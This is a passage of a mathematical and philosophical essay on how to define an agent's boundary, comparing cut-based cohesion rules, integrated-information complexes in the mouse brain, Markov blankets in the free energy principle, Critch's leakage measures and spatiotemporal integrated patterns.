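Suppose again that $A$ and $B$ both qualify and overlap, and let $U$ be their union. The weakest cut of $U$ divides it into $S$ and $T$. This cut must divide $A$ or $B$ as well. If it left both of them whole, they would have to lie on the same side, because they share a cell, and then there would be nothing on the other side. Say that it divides $A$. The links it cuts inside $A$ are some of the links it cuts in $U$, so

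$$m(A) \;\le\; s(A\cap S,\, A\cap T) \;\le\; s(S,T) = m(U)$$

But $U$ is larger than $A$, so the rule requires $m(A) > m(U)$, a contradiction. The argument is the same if the cut divides $B$.

A qualifying region is connected, because its weakest internal cut must be stronger than the whole substrate's and therefore greater than zero. Single cells never qualify, which leaves at most $n - 2$ regions.

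### Both rules on the seven cells

In the seven-cell network, the two links to $g$ have strength 1 and all other links, including the bridge $c$–$d$, have strength 3. The table lists the figures for the three regions that qualify and three that don't.

| Region | Boundary capacity | Lowest capacity of a smaller part | Weakest internal cut | Strongest such cut in a larger set | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
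| $abc$ | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | both rules |
| $def$ | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | both rules |
| $abcdef$ | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | both rules |
| $ab$ | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 | neither |
| $cd$ | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | neither |
| $defg$ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | neither |

For $abc$, the boundary consists of the bridge and the link $g$–$a$, whose strengths add up to 4. Its smaller part with the lowest capacity is $\{b\}$, which has two links of strength 3. Those two links are also its weakest internal cut, because cutting off any corner of the triangle means cutting two links. For $abcdef$, the boundary consists of the two links to $g$, and the weakest internal cut is the bridge. The region $cd$ fails the cohesion rule because it ties with $abcdef$, which is just as hard to cut.

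The loop-crossing condition admitted 62 regions here. The cohesion rule admits only the three regions, and the thin-boundary rule admits the same three plus the seven single cells, which could be excluded by requiring a region to have at least two cells. The three regions are also the ones most people would pick from a drawing of the network.

Both rules help decide which side of a boundary is the agent. A region and its complement have the same boundary capacity but different parts. The complement of $abc$ is $defg$, which fails the thin-boundary rule because $g$ alone has a capacity of only 2. *Edge Connectivity Augmentation in Near-Linear Time* points out this asymmetry, which is surprising given that the links have no direction. Under the thin-boundary rule, only the boundary around $g$ still has a qualifying region on each side. The cohesion rule admits $abcdef$ there and excludes $g$.

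The two rules agree on the seven cells, but they can differ sharply for larger bodies. Suppose a body is a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 cells in a larger grid, and each cell is linked only to its nearest neighbours. Let the links inside the body have strength $p$ and those through its surface strength $q$. The surface has 60,000 links, so the boundary capacity is $60{,}000q$, while a single corner cell has a capacity of $3p + 3q$. The body can satisfy the thin-boundary rule only if $p$ is more than 19,999 times $q$. If the cells are ten times as wide, the cube has 10 cells along each edge, and the required ratio drops to 199. Whether the rule counts the body as an agent can therefore depend on the chosen cell size.

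The cohesion rule doesn't have this problem in the same example. The weakest cut inside the body removes a corner cell and has strength $3p$, whatever the body's size. Any larger set contains a cell outside the body with at most three neighbours in the set, so cutting at most three links separates that cell from the rest. The body therefore qualifies whenever $p$ exceeds the strength of every link at or beyond its surface. This makes the cohesion rule better for fine-grained models, though it would admit a rock in thin air as easily as a bacterium.

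### Links that are stronger in one direction

A feedback link may be strong in one direction and weak or absent in the other. If boundary capacity is the sum of both directions, the proof for the thin-boundary rule still works, because the links between any two groups of cells have a single total. But then a strong one-way influence counts as much as a strong two-way exchange.

The proof fails if we count only outgoing links. A link from $A \setminus B$ into the shared part leaves $A \setminus B$ but neither $A$ nor $B$, so it adds only to the right side of the inequality. For a counterexample with three cells, let $x$ and $z$ each send $y$ a link of strength 2, and let $y$ send each of them a link of strength 1. Each cell then has an outgoing capacity of 2, while the regions $\{x,y\}$ and $\{y,z\}$ each have an outgoing capacity of 1, from the links $y \to z$ and $y \to x$ respectively.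 Both regions qualify, and they overlap in $y$.

The rule still fails if we take the weaker of the two directions as the boundary capacity. If we add a fourth cell that sends links of strength 2 to $x$ and $z$ and receives nothing, the boundary capacity is 2 for each of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and 1 for each of the two pairs, so the overlapping pairs still qualify.

The cohesion rule is more robust. Its proof relies on just one property of the strength measure, which mathematicians call monotonicity: adding cells to either side of a cut never lowers the cut's strength. The weaker of two directions has this property. If we define

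$$s(S,T) = \min\big(s(S\to T),\; s(T\to S)\big)$$

then adding cells can't lower either of the two sums, so it can't lower the smaller one. The proof goes through unchanged, and the rule now applies to directed feedback. A region that qualifies has links in both directions across every internal cut, which means that all its cells can influence one another without going outside it.

This internal feedback does not guarantee a loop through the boundary. Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022), in *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, illustrate their method on a toy nervous system with ten nodes. Five nodes stand for the brain, four for sensory nerves that only send signals to it, and one for motor nerves that only receive signals from it. The five brain nodes qualify under the directed cohesion rule, with a weakest cut of 1, and four of them form a tighter core with a weakest cut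 of 2. But no feedback loop crosses the boundary around the five brain nodes, because the toy network leaves out the surroundings through which an animal's movements affect its senses. A definition of agents that uses the cohesion rule should therefore also keep the loop clause.

### Complexes in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists use the term "complexes", from a theory of consciousness called integrated information theory, for sets that satisfy the cohesion rule. Neuroscientists can measure the strength of a cut by information instead of links. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) defines the loss caused by splitting a system as the mutual information between its two parts. Adding variables to either part never lowers the mutual information, so the proof covers this measure too. The proof does not cover integrated information, the theory's own measure,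 because adding variables can lower it.

Finding complexes by computing the weakest cut of every possible set is impractical beyond a few dozen nodes. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2020), in *Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems*, introduced a much faster method that still finds every complex. It splits the whole network at its weakest cut, then splits each piece the same way until only single nodes remain. By the argument in the proof, no complex can lie across one of these cuts unless it is the whole piece being cut, so every complex must be among the pieces. A network of $n$ nodes gives $n - 1$ pieces with more than one node, so the seven cells require computing 6 weakest cuts instead of 120.

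The 2022 study applied this method to a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain, in this case a mouse's. The map divides each half of the brain into 213 regions, making 426 nodes, and gives the strength of the connection from each region to every other. Kitazono and colleagues used the weaker of the two directions as the strength of a cut because they were looking for the parts of the brain that support consciousness, and several theories hold that these parts must exchange signals in both directions.

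The strongest complexes consisted mainly of regions in the isocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. The third strongest also included the claustrum, which researchers have long associated with consciousness, and part of the amygdala, whose role in consciousness is unclear. Weaker complexes enclosed these and also included regions of the thalamus, then other areas. The cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebrum but contributes little to consciousness, belonged only to weak complexes.

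When Kitazono and colleagues repeated the analysis without regard to direction, most of this pattern disappeared. The strongest complexes now included regions from almost all the major divisions of the brain. The strongest one contained the caudoputamen, a region deep in the brain, because it connects strongly to the frontal pole of the cortex, although the connection back is weak. In this brain, which regions form the strongest complexes depends heavily on whether the measure requires influence to go both ways.

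Kitazono and colleagues compare the network to a mountain, with the complexes as its contour lines. The peaks are main complexes, which contain no smaller set stronger than themselves. The mouse brain has five main complexes, but four are weak and consist of only two regions each, so they regard the brain as almost a single module. Around the one large main complex there are many larger complexes, each inside the next. The cohesion rule puts them in order, but it doesn't show whether they amount to one agent, several or none.

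The map also records anatomical connections, not moment-to-moment activity. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* applied the approach to brain activity measured with functional MRI and again found that the central cores were mostly cortical. They tended to include places where electrical stimulation had altered people's perception. These results support the use of directed complexes in research on consciousness, but neither study tested whether complexes are agents.

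### The cost of ruling out overlap

The rule allows only nested or disjoint complexes in any network, so the laminarity of the complexes in the mouse brain is not a discovery about brains or agents. Small changes to the rule remove it. Kitazono and colleagues consider a reversed version, in which a set qualifies if it is harder to cut than every smaller set inside it. In a network where all nodes are linked equally strongly, larger sets are always harder to cut, so every set of two or more nodes qualifies and most of them overlap. Kitazono and colleagues prefer the original rule partly because it gives a hierarchy.

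Weakening the thin-boundary rule has a similar effect. Borgatti and colleagues define an alpha set as one in which each member has more links to other members than to outsiders. This applies the LS condition to single members but not to larger parts. In their example network of twelve people, persons 1, 2 and 3 form an alpha set, and so do persons 1, 3 and 4.

Two groups that share a member can both fail the two original rules. Suppose that five people make up two committees of three with the same chair, and that every two people on the same committee have a link of strength 3. Each committee has a boundary capacity of 6, from the chair's links to the other committee. An ordinary member also has a capacity of 6, so neither committee satisfies the thin-boundary rule. The weakest internal cut is 6 both for each committee and for the group of five, so neither committee satisfies the cohesion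 rule. If the five have only weak links to anyone else, the group of five satisfies both rules. Under the reversed cohesion rule, both committees would qualify, but so would each of the six linked pairs.

The proof for the cohesion rule shows that this pattern is general, because the union of two overlapping sets is always at least as hard to cut as the weaker of the two, so the weaker set can never qualify. Adopting either rule therefore means deciding in advance that two agents can't share a member unless one contains the other, even though people often belong to more than one organisation. This restriction makes it much easier to count agents and arrange them in levels, but it needs an argument based on what agents are, which neither proof provides.

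## Markov blankets as agent boundaries

The loop-crossing condition, the thin-boundary rule and the cohesion rule all start from the links between cells, whereas a Markov blanket separates inside from outside using probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 to help reason about large numbers of uncertain variables. Since about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used it much more ambitiously, to describe the boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

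### Pearl's definition

Let $I$ stand for the variables inside, $E$ for those outside, and $B$ for a third set. Then $B$ is a Markov blanket if

$$p(I,E\mid B)=p(I\mid B)\,p(E\mid B)$$

$B$ screens off the inside $I$ from the outside $E$, which means that anyone who knows $B$ learns nothing more about $I$ by also learning about $E$. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that some authors call any such set a blanket and reserve the term "Markov boundary" for the smallest one.

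Pearl's variables belong to a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are the variables its own arrows point to. Its Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

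*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2022) uses the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A doctor's intention leads to a blow with a hammer, and a patient's intention leads to a motor command from the cortex. Either the blow or the command can activate neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. The blanket of the motor command contains the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer. The hammer belongs there even though it has no effect on the command. If we know that the neurons have fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a motor command less likely, because the blow already explains the firing. If we left the hammer out of the blanket, the doctor's intention would still carry information about the motor command.

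Every variable in such a network has a blanket, even if it is only the trivial one made up of all the other variables. So having a blanket is not enough to pick out an agent.

A substrate with feedback loops doesn't fit directly into a Bayesian network, but it does if each cell has a separate variable for each time step, with arrows only from one step to the next. Pearl's blanket for a cell's state at time $t$ then spans three time steps, because it includes the cells that affected it at $t-1$, the cells it affects at $t+1$, and the other cells at $t$ that affect those later cells. Friston needs a blanket of variables at a single moment, and this difference causes much of the trouble described below.

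### Sensory and active states

Friston's free energy principle holds that one can interpret any system with a Markov blanket as inferring the state of its surroundings. It divides all variables into external states $e$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $i$. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. The four groups change according to

$$\dot e=f_e(e,s,a)+\omega_e,\quad \dot s=f_s(e,s,a)+\omega_s,\quad \dot a=f_a(s,a,i)+\omega_a,\quad \dot i=f_i(s,a,i)+\omega_i$$

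where each $\omega$ is random noise. Internal and external states don't appear in each other's equations. Internal states also have no direct effect on sensory states, and external states have none on active states.

These equations allow a loop from external states to sensory, internal and active states and back to external ones. In the bacterium, the sugar at the surface would be external, the receptors sensory, the chemistry behind them internal and the flagellar motors active. This looks like a definition of an agent's boundary because the blanket is a layer of cells, like a membrane, with one part for perception and one for action, and the loop that crosses it is the kind that the loop-crossing condition requires.

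Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) applied the scheme to a simulated "primordial soup". As Bruineberg and colleagues describe it, particles move through a viscous fluid and exert short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces on each other, though a third exert no electrochemical force. At the end of the run, the program recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and labelled the eight most densely linked as internal. Their parents, children and co-parents made up the blanket, which surrounded the internal particles like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, given short-range forces and densely packed particles. They also object that Friston gives no reason for leaving out the mechanical forces and that he fixed the number of internal particles arbitrarily.

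### Screening off without feedback

A Markov blanket screens off the inside of a region from the outside, whereas the loop-crossing condition requires influence to leave the region and come back. Either can occur without the other. Every node in a Bayesian network has a blanket, but the network has no loops. And if every cell inside a region exchanges influence directly with every cell outside it, loops cross the region's boundary but no layer of cells separates the two sides.

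A rock in still air at its own temperature has a very good Markov blanket, because in matter at thermal equilibrium whose particles act only on near neighbours, a thick enough surface layer exactly screens off the interior from the surroundings. The rock doesn't need to sense, act or maintain itself to have this blanket. In a fine-grained model it also meets the loop-crossing condition, so neither criterion rules it out as an agent.

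The blanket criterion admits many regions in the seven-cell network. Suppose that a cell's state is independent of the rest of the network once we know the states of the cells it is linked to. The blanket of a connected interior is then the set of outside cells linked to it. If we treat each of the 62 connected regions as an interior, 27 leave at least one cell beyond the blanket. If we count the blanket as part of the agent, as a membrane is part of a living cell, these 27 interiors give 14 different agents. They include $abc$, $def$ and $abcdef$, the three regions that the thin-boundary and cohesion rules also select. They also include $abcd$ and $cdef$, which overlap, and $afg$, in which the weakly linked cell $g$ is the interior.

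### A chain without a blanket

It is natural to assume that if inside and outside affect each other only through some layer, that layer is a blanket. The following three variables show that the assumption is false:

$$dx=-x\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_x,\qquad db=(x-b)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_b,\qquad dy=(b-y)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_y$$

The $W$ terms are independent noise sources of equal strength (the diffusion matrix is the identity). Apart from the noise, $x$ drifts back to zero, $b$ drifts towards $x$, and $y$ drifts towards $b$. Neither $x$ nor $y$ appears in the other's equation, so any influence from $x$ to $y$ must go through $b$.

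In the steady state, the variances and covariances no longer change. We can set their rates of change to zero and solve for them one after another. The variance of $x$, for example, changes at the rate $2-2\,\mathrm{var}(x)$, so it must be 1. The covariance of $x$ and $b$ changes at the rate $\mathrm{var}(x)-2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,b)$, so it must be $1/2$. In the order $x$, $b$, $y$, the whole matrix is

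$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac32&\tfrac78\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac78&\tfrac{15}{8}\end{pmatrix}$$

All three variables are Gaussian, so the covariance of $x$ and $y$ that remains once we know $b$ is

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y\mid b)=\mathrm{cov}(x,y)-\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,b)\,\mathrm{cov}(b,y)}{\mathrm{var}(b)}=\frac14-\frac{7}{24}=-\frac1{24}\approx-0.042$$

If $b$ were a blanket, this would be zero.

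The reason is that $y$ follows $b$ with a delay. Suppose we know the present value of $b$ and then learn that $x$ is high. $x$ has probably been pulling $b$ upwards, so $b$ was probably lower a moment ago, and $y$ is still adjusting to that lower value. A high $x$ is therefore evidence for a low $y$. The whole history of $b$ would screen off $x$ from $y$ completely, because $y$ depends only on that history and its own noise.

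The failure is small here and gets much smaller with weaker links. If both links have strength $c$ instead of 1, so that $b$ drifts towards $cx$ and $y$ towards $cb$, the remaining covariance is

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y\mid b)=-\frac{c^4}{16+8c^2}$$

At $c=0.1$ it is about $-0.000006$, which nobody would notice in real data.

If $b$ also acts on $x$, and $y$ on $b$, with all four links of the same strength $c$, then $b$ is an exact blanket between $x$ and $y$. The system is stable as long as $c$ is below about 0.7. For Gaussian variables, a zero in the inverse of the covariance matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. When influence is symmetric and the noise is equal, that inverse has a zero wherever a direct link is missing, as it is between $x$ and $y$. Such a system is at equilibrium, like the rock.

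*Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (Boege, Drton and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem about systems of this type. A variable is an ancestor of another if it influences the other directly or through other variables, and every variable counts as its own ancestor. If we know only which direct influences are missing, we can rely only on the conditional independences that follow from variables having no common ancestor. In the three-variable chain, $x$ is an ancestor of every variable, so the missing link between $x$ and $y$ does not guarantee any conditional independence.

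In Friston's scheme, the perception-action loop runs from external states to internal ones and back. Each is then an ancestor of the other, so the theorem no longer guarantees their independence. This removes the general reason to expect a blanket there, even though the loop makes the blanket attractive as an agent's boundary.

### The dispute over sparse coupling

A system has sparse coupling when its inside and outside do not directly influence each other. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) calls this the local Markov condition, and uses "global Markov condition" to mean that inside and outside are independent given the blanket. Early accounts of the free energy principle treated sparse coupling as enough to produce a blanket.

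Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed with counterexamples that sparse coupling neither implies a Markov blanket nor follows from one. The chain has sparse coupling without a blanket, and other systems have a blanket even though their inside and outside act on each other directly. They addressed only specific formal problems and left open whether Friston could fix them.

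In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how often blankets occur in the simplest systems that could have them, where every influence is linear and weak. Friston's equations produce a blanket to a first approximation, but a more exact one shows a dependence between inside and outside whenever the same blanket variable acts on both, unless several such effects cancel. Some arrangements avoid this, such as a ring in which influence runs only one way, but they too generally lose their blanket when the links are stronger. Systems with perfectly symmetric coupling keep theirs. They conclude that exact blankets arise only for particular parameter values, and that the required symmetry is unusual in living things, whose exchanges with their surroundings are asymmetric.

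Friston's own answer was to restrict the class of systems. A system's average motion splits into a part that moves it towards more probable states and a part, called the solenoidal flow, that circulates among equally probable ones. A system in equilibrium has no solenoidal flow. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, excludes solenoidal coupling between the active and internal states on one side and the sensory and external states on the other. This rules out the chain, where the solenoidal coupling between $x$ and $y$ has size $1/4$ even though they have no direct link.

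Biehl and colleagues found that a strict version of this restriction rules out some of the influences that sensory and active states are supposed to have. If solenoidal coupling is also absent between external and sensory states and between active and internal ones, every direct influence between groups must be mutual or absent. Internal states don't directly affect sensory states, so sensory states can't directly affect internal ones. By the same reasoning, active states can't directly affect external ones. The four groups then form a line, in the order external, sensory, active, internal. It's doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" are still good names, since sensory states can affect internal states only through active ones.

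A later version, which Aguilera and colleagues also discuss, is looser. It permits solenoidal coupling between external and sensory states and between active and internal states. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, work out when this version gives a blanket. If the steady state is Gaussian and the dynamics are linear, it does so exactly when

$$Q_{es}H_{si}=0$$

where $Q_{es}$ is the solenoidal coupling between external and sensory states, and $H_{si}$ is the entry for sensory and internal states in the inverse of the covariance matrix. In nonlinear systems they need a further condition of locality, under which the coupling between two variables depends only on those two.

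A real perception-action loop can meet this condition. Take one variable of each kind, with noise as in the chain and the following average rates of change:

$$\dot e=-1.5e+0.5a,\qquad \dot s=2e-2.5s+a,\qquad \dot a=2i-2.5a+s,\qquad \dot i=-1.5i+0.5s$$

In this system, $e$ influences $s$, $s$ influences $i$, $i$ influences $a$, and $a$ influences $e$. The covariance of $e$ and $i$ given $s$ and $a$ is exactly zero, so $s$ and $a$ form a blanket. Halving both coefficients that equal 2 keeps all the links but changes this conditional covariance to about 0.006. Whether the blanket exists therefore depends on how strong the influences are as well as on which are missing.

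The example is also symmetric between agent and environment. Swapping $e$ with $i$ and $s$ with $a$ leaves the four equations unchanged, so they don't determine whether $i$ or $e$ is inside the agent. The loop-crossing condition likewise doesn't distinguish a region from its complement.

None of this contradicts the calculations of Aguilera and colleagues. Heins and Da Costa accept their main result but question whether systems with blankets are rare. That depends on which systems one expects to meet. If the variables in a large system interact only with near neighbours, most entries of $Q$ and $H$ are zero. The nonzero entries then rarely coincide, so a product like $Q_{es}H_{si}$ is very likely to be zero. Heins and Da Costa leave the question of whether real systems are local in this sense to future work. Sakthivadivel studied large systems of this kind in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional,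 Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, using a weak blanket in place of an exact one. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), however, argue in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that blankets are highly unusual in living systems, because their recurrent interactions spread dependence between system and environment.

The sceptics have the stronger case against using exact blankets to pick out agents, since the rock in still air has one and the bacterium, which keeps itself far from equilibrium, probably doesn't. Their case is weaker against approximate blankets. In the chain, the remaining dependence between inside and outside can be slight when influence is weak, and locality may well reduce it further. But an approximate criterion requires a measure of the remaining dependence and a decision about how much to tolerate.

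### The map and the territory

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection. Pearl's blankets are features of a diagram that a scientist draws to make inferences, whereas Friston and his followers treat blankets as boundaries that organisms have. Bruineberg and colleagues propose calling the two "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argue that the success of the first lends no support to claims about the second. In their view, anyone who wants to draw conclusions about minds or organisms from blankets needs extra premises, which then provide most of the support for those conclusions.

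"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" finds that many publications shift from using a Markov blanket to model a system to treating it as a real boundary of that system. In a 2018 paper, Allen and Friston first write that one can describe a boundary as a Markov blanket, which is a remark about models. On the next page they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Other writers treat the same blanket as a statistical, spatial, causal and epistemic boundary at once, although these need not coincide.

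The knee-jerk example shows why the definition alone can't supply an agent's boundary. With the motor command as the internal state, the blanket includes the doctor's hammer, which isn't part of the patient. Making the spinal neurons internal instead doesn't solve the problem, because if someone else kicked the patient's leg, the kick would be in the blanket as another cause of the leg's movement. Nothing in the network distinguishes causes that belong to the patient from causes that only share an effect with them. The blanket also changes with the detail of the model. In a finer model, the hammer strikes a tendon, the tendon stretches a muscle, and a nerve carries the signal to the spinal cord, so the hammer is no longer directly connected to the neurons.

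The approach is also circular. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that one can find the blanket only after choosing what is internal, and that a different choice gives a different blanket. The approach therefore fails the requirement that a boundary theory not assume the agent it is meant to find. One could instead try every possible interior, but in the seven-cell network this gives 14 overlapping candidates and no way to choose among them.

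One of the more than thirty commentaries published with the paper argued that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that depending on auxiliary assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to regard blankets as mere instruments. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view about reinforcement learning. The commentary seems right that having several boundaries doesn't make any of them unreal. Both ways of drawing the boundary in Bohr's example of the person with the stick may be facts about the world. But the auxiliary assumptions then belong in the theory, where others can examine them.

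The charge of confusing map and territory also has less force once the substrate is fixed. Given the chain's three variables and their laws, $b$ doesn't screen off $x$ from $y$, and the modeller can't change that. The modeller does choose which variables to include and which of them to call internal. Theories that start from links also face the problem of choosing variables.

### Directed boundaries that leak

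Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, proposes a version that is approximate from the start. Critch wanted a definition of the boundary of a living system that would be useful in AI safety, for instance in describing what it means to confine a system or to respect a person's autonomy. He divides the state of the world into four parts:

| Critch's term | Role | Friston's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
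| Viscera, $V$ | the interior | internal states |
| Active boundary, $A$ | carries influence outwards; mainly the viscera control it | active states |
| Passive boundary, $P$ | carries influence inwards; mainly the environment controls it | sensory states |
| Environment, $E$ | everything else | external states |

The world moves in discrete steps, and the next state depends only on the present one. Critch measures leakage by conditional mutual information. The quantity $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z$, and it is zero exactly when $Z$ screens off $X$ from $Y$. He defines one leakage for each direction:

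$$\text{infiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{exfiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t\mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values for all time steps into one, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is the information that the environment gives about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the system's present state gives. Exfiltration is the corresponding information from the viscera about the next state of the passive boundary and environment. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

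As an example of a leak, suppose the environment is a fair coin tossed at each step. The viscera normally copy the passive boundary, but with probability $\varepsilon$ they copy the coin directly, and the active boundary copies the viscera's previous state. Infiltration is zero when $\varepsilon$ is 0, about 0.05 bits per step when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and 1 bit per step when $\varepsilon$ is 1.

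These formulas compare one moment with the next, so they avoid the problem with the chain. Let $x$ be the viscera, $b$ the active boundary and $y$ the environment, with no passive boundary, and let the chain advance in small steps in which each variable responds only to present values. Then the next value of $y$ depends on the present $b$ and $y$ but not on $x$, so exfiltration is zero. Infiltration is also zero, because $y$ affects neither $x$ nor $b$. By Critch's definition, the chain therefore has a perfect boundary, although it has no static blanket. In effect, he measures how far a system departs from Friston's sparse coupling, and he doesn't need the present states of inside and outside to be independent. This seems the better measure for finding agents, because a delay in the boundary no longer counts as a leak.

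Two numbers can also distinguish boundaries that let information or matter through in different directions. Because the measures come in degrees, they let us rank candidate boundaries instead of rejecting nearly all of them for tiny violations.

The result still depends on the length of a time step. If the step is long enough, a change in $x$ can pass through $b$ and reach $y$ within that step, which looks like exfiltration. The result also depends on how $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines time steps. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, paramecia, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If $\operatorname{Agg}$ is the maximum, this single exchange can determine the score for a whole lifetime, whereas it would hardly affect an average over the lifetime. Critch wouldn't call the exchange a violation if both organisms' decision-making allows for it.

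Critch leaves the division into four parts to whoever applies the definition. Putting the whole world into the boundary would make both leakages zero, because the viscera and the environment would be empty. A rule for finding boundaries would therefore have to limit the size of the boundary or reward a large interior. The two measures also don't identify which side is living, because exchanging $V$ with $E$ and $A$ with $P$ swaps infiltration and exfiltration.

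To capture life, Critch also requires that the boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the boundary in existence. Formally, a decision rule gives the probabilities of the next $V$ and $A$ from the present $V$, $A$ and $P$, ignoring $E$. But any system with zero infiltration follows some rule of this form exactly, including a rock with a good boundary, and that boundary can last for millions of years. Excluding the rock would require restricting which rules count as decisions, and Critch leaves the choice of rules open. He avoids the word "agent" for what he defines because he thinks many living systems are not very agentic.

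Critch defines the four parts as features of the world's state, so they needn't be separate places. The boundary could therefore, in principle, move from one set of cells to another as an organism swims, if someone specifies which cells it occupies at each moment.

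## Boundaries that move and exchange matter

A region is a fixed set of cells of the substrate, so it can't follow a bacterium as it swims. Letting each cell stand for one molecule in the drop doesn't help, because the region would then follow the same molecules wherever they went, and would end up scattered through the drop as the bacterium replaced them.

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, call these difficulties motility and metabolism, and add a third, counterfactual variation. The bacterium could have swum left or right, occupying different cells in each case. Even a list that gives the agent's cells separately for each moment therefore fails if the same list is used for every possible history. They make this objection to a method by Krakauer and colleagues, in which the agent's variables are selected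 anew at each time step, but using averages over all histories.

### The grasshopper's hop

Sam Eisenstat, who works on agent foundations, made a similar argument against using Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents, and Abram Demski, who works in the same field, reported it in 2023. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the argument with a grasshopper. Suppose that a Bayesian network has a variable for each small region of space at each moment, and that the grasshopper may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes in this network, and it encloses another fixed set. If the enclosed set includes both landing places, it always includes some empty air, and if it leaves one out, it sometimes misses the grasshopper. This problem doesn't arise for something that sits still or follows a predictable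 path, but almost everything we would call an agent responds to what it senses.

Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket depends on which variables are independent before we know their values. Once we know all the values, no variable provides new information about another, so every set of nodes is trivially a blanket. A modeller could instead use one node to represent the grasshopper wherever it is, but would need to have identified the agent already.

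John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, and nothing requires it to be a set of nodes. The temperature and lighting at the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is, could be part of one. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the whole substrate and $\partial(x)$ the set of cells at the agent's surface when the substrate is in state $x$. The blanket is then

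$$B_t = x_{\partial(x(t))}(t)$$

which is a function of all the variables, and which cells it depends on can differ from one history to the next.

Demski accepted the reply and withdrew his claim, but Wentworth thought the simplest version of the blanket idea still lacked a way to locate the agent. Demski answered that one can know surface temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the surface is. That is true, but finding agents in a physical system requires the function $\partial$, which the definition of a blanket doesn't provide.

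Demski still worried about cause and effect. In a causal network, the arrows show what would happen if someone changed a node. The grasshopper's surface temperature is not a node, and warming a particular place changes that temperature only if the grasshopper is there. So the arrows no longer show which are the agent's inputs and which are its outputs, a distinction that Critch's directed boundaries depend on. One suggestion in the same discussion was to build a simpler causal model of the agent and its surroundings, with a map from detailed states to simple ones under which every intervention on the details corresponds to an intervention on the simple model. That would restore inputs and outputs, if someone can find the map.

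### Patterns across space and time

Biehl and colleagues represent agents as spatiotemporal patterns rather than as sets of variables. A pattern assigns particular values to particular cells at particular times, such as "cell 1 is on at time 0 and cell 2 is on at time 1". It occurs in some histories and not in others. If a bacterium's whole life is one pattern, that pattern can cover different cells at different times. If the bacterium swims left in one history and right in another, the two histories contain different patterns.

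Most patterns are arbitrary collections of values, so a theory needs a way to select the interesting ones. Let $x_O$ be a pattern on a set $O$ of cells at given times, and let $\pi$ divide $O$ into two or more blocks. The specific local integration of the pattern with respect to $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{SLI}_\pi(x_O)=\log_2\frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}$$

This compares how often the whole pattern occurs with how often its blocks would occur together by chance. Complete local integration is the lowest value over all ways of dividing the pattern:

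$$\mathrm{CLI}(x_O)=\min_\pi \mathrm{SLI}_\pi(x_O)$$

Biehl proposes counting a pattern as an entity if this minimum is positive. A bacterium should have a high value, because half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one. A rock should have a lower value when divided in space, because half a rock is still a rock, but it is strongly integrated over time.

In one example, ten cells form a ring and each copies the previous state of its left-hand neighbour, so lit cells seem to travel round the ring. Each cell starts on with probability 1/8, independently of the others. The pattern "cell 1 on at time 0, cell 2 on at time 1, cell 3 on at time 2" occurs whenever cell 1 starts on, so the pattern and each of its parts have probability 1/8. Dividing it into two blocks gives $\log_2\frac{1/8}{1/64}=3$ bits, and dividing it into three gives 6 bits. Its complete local integration is the smallest such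 value, 3 bits. The pattern "cell 1 on at times 0, 1 and 2" requires three different cells to start on, so its probability is 1/512 and every way of dividing it gives 0. By this measure, only the pattern that follows the moving light is integrated.

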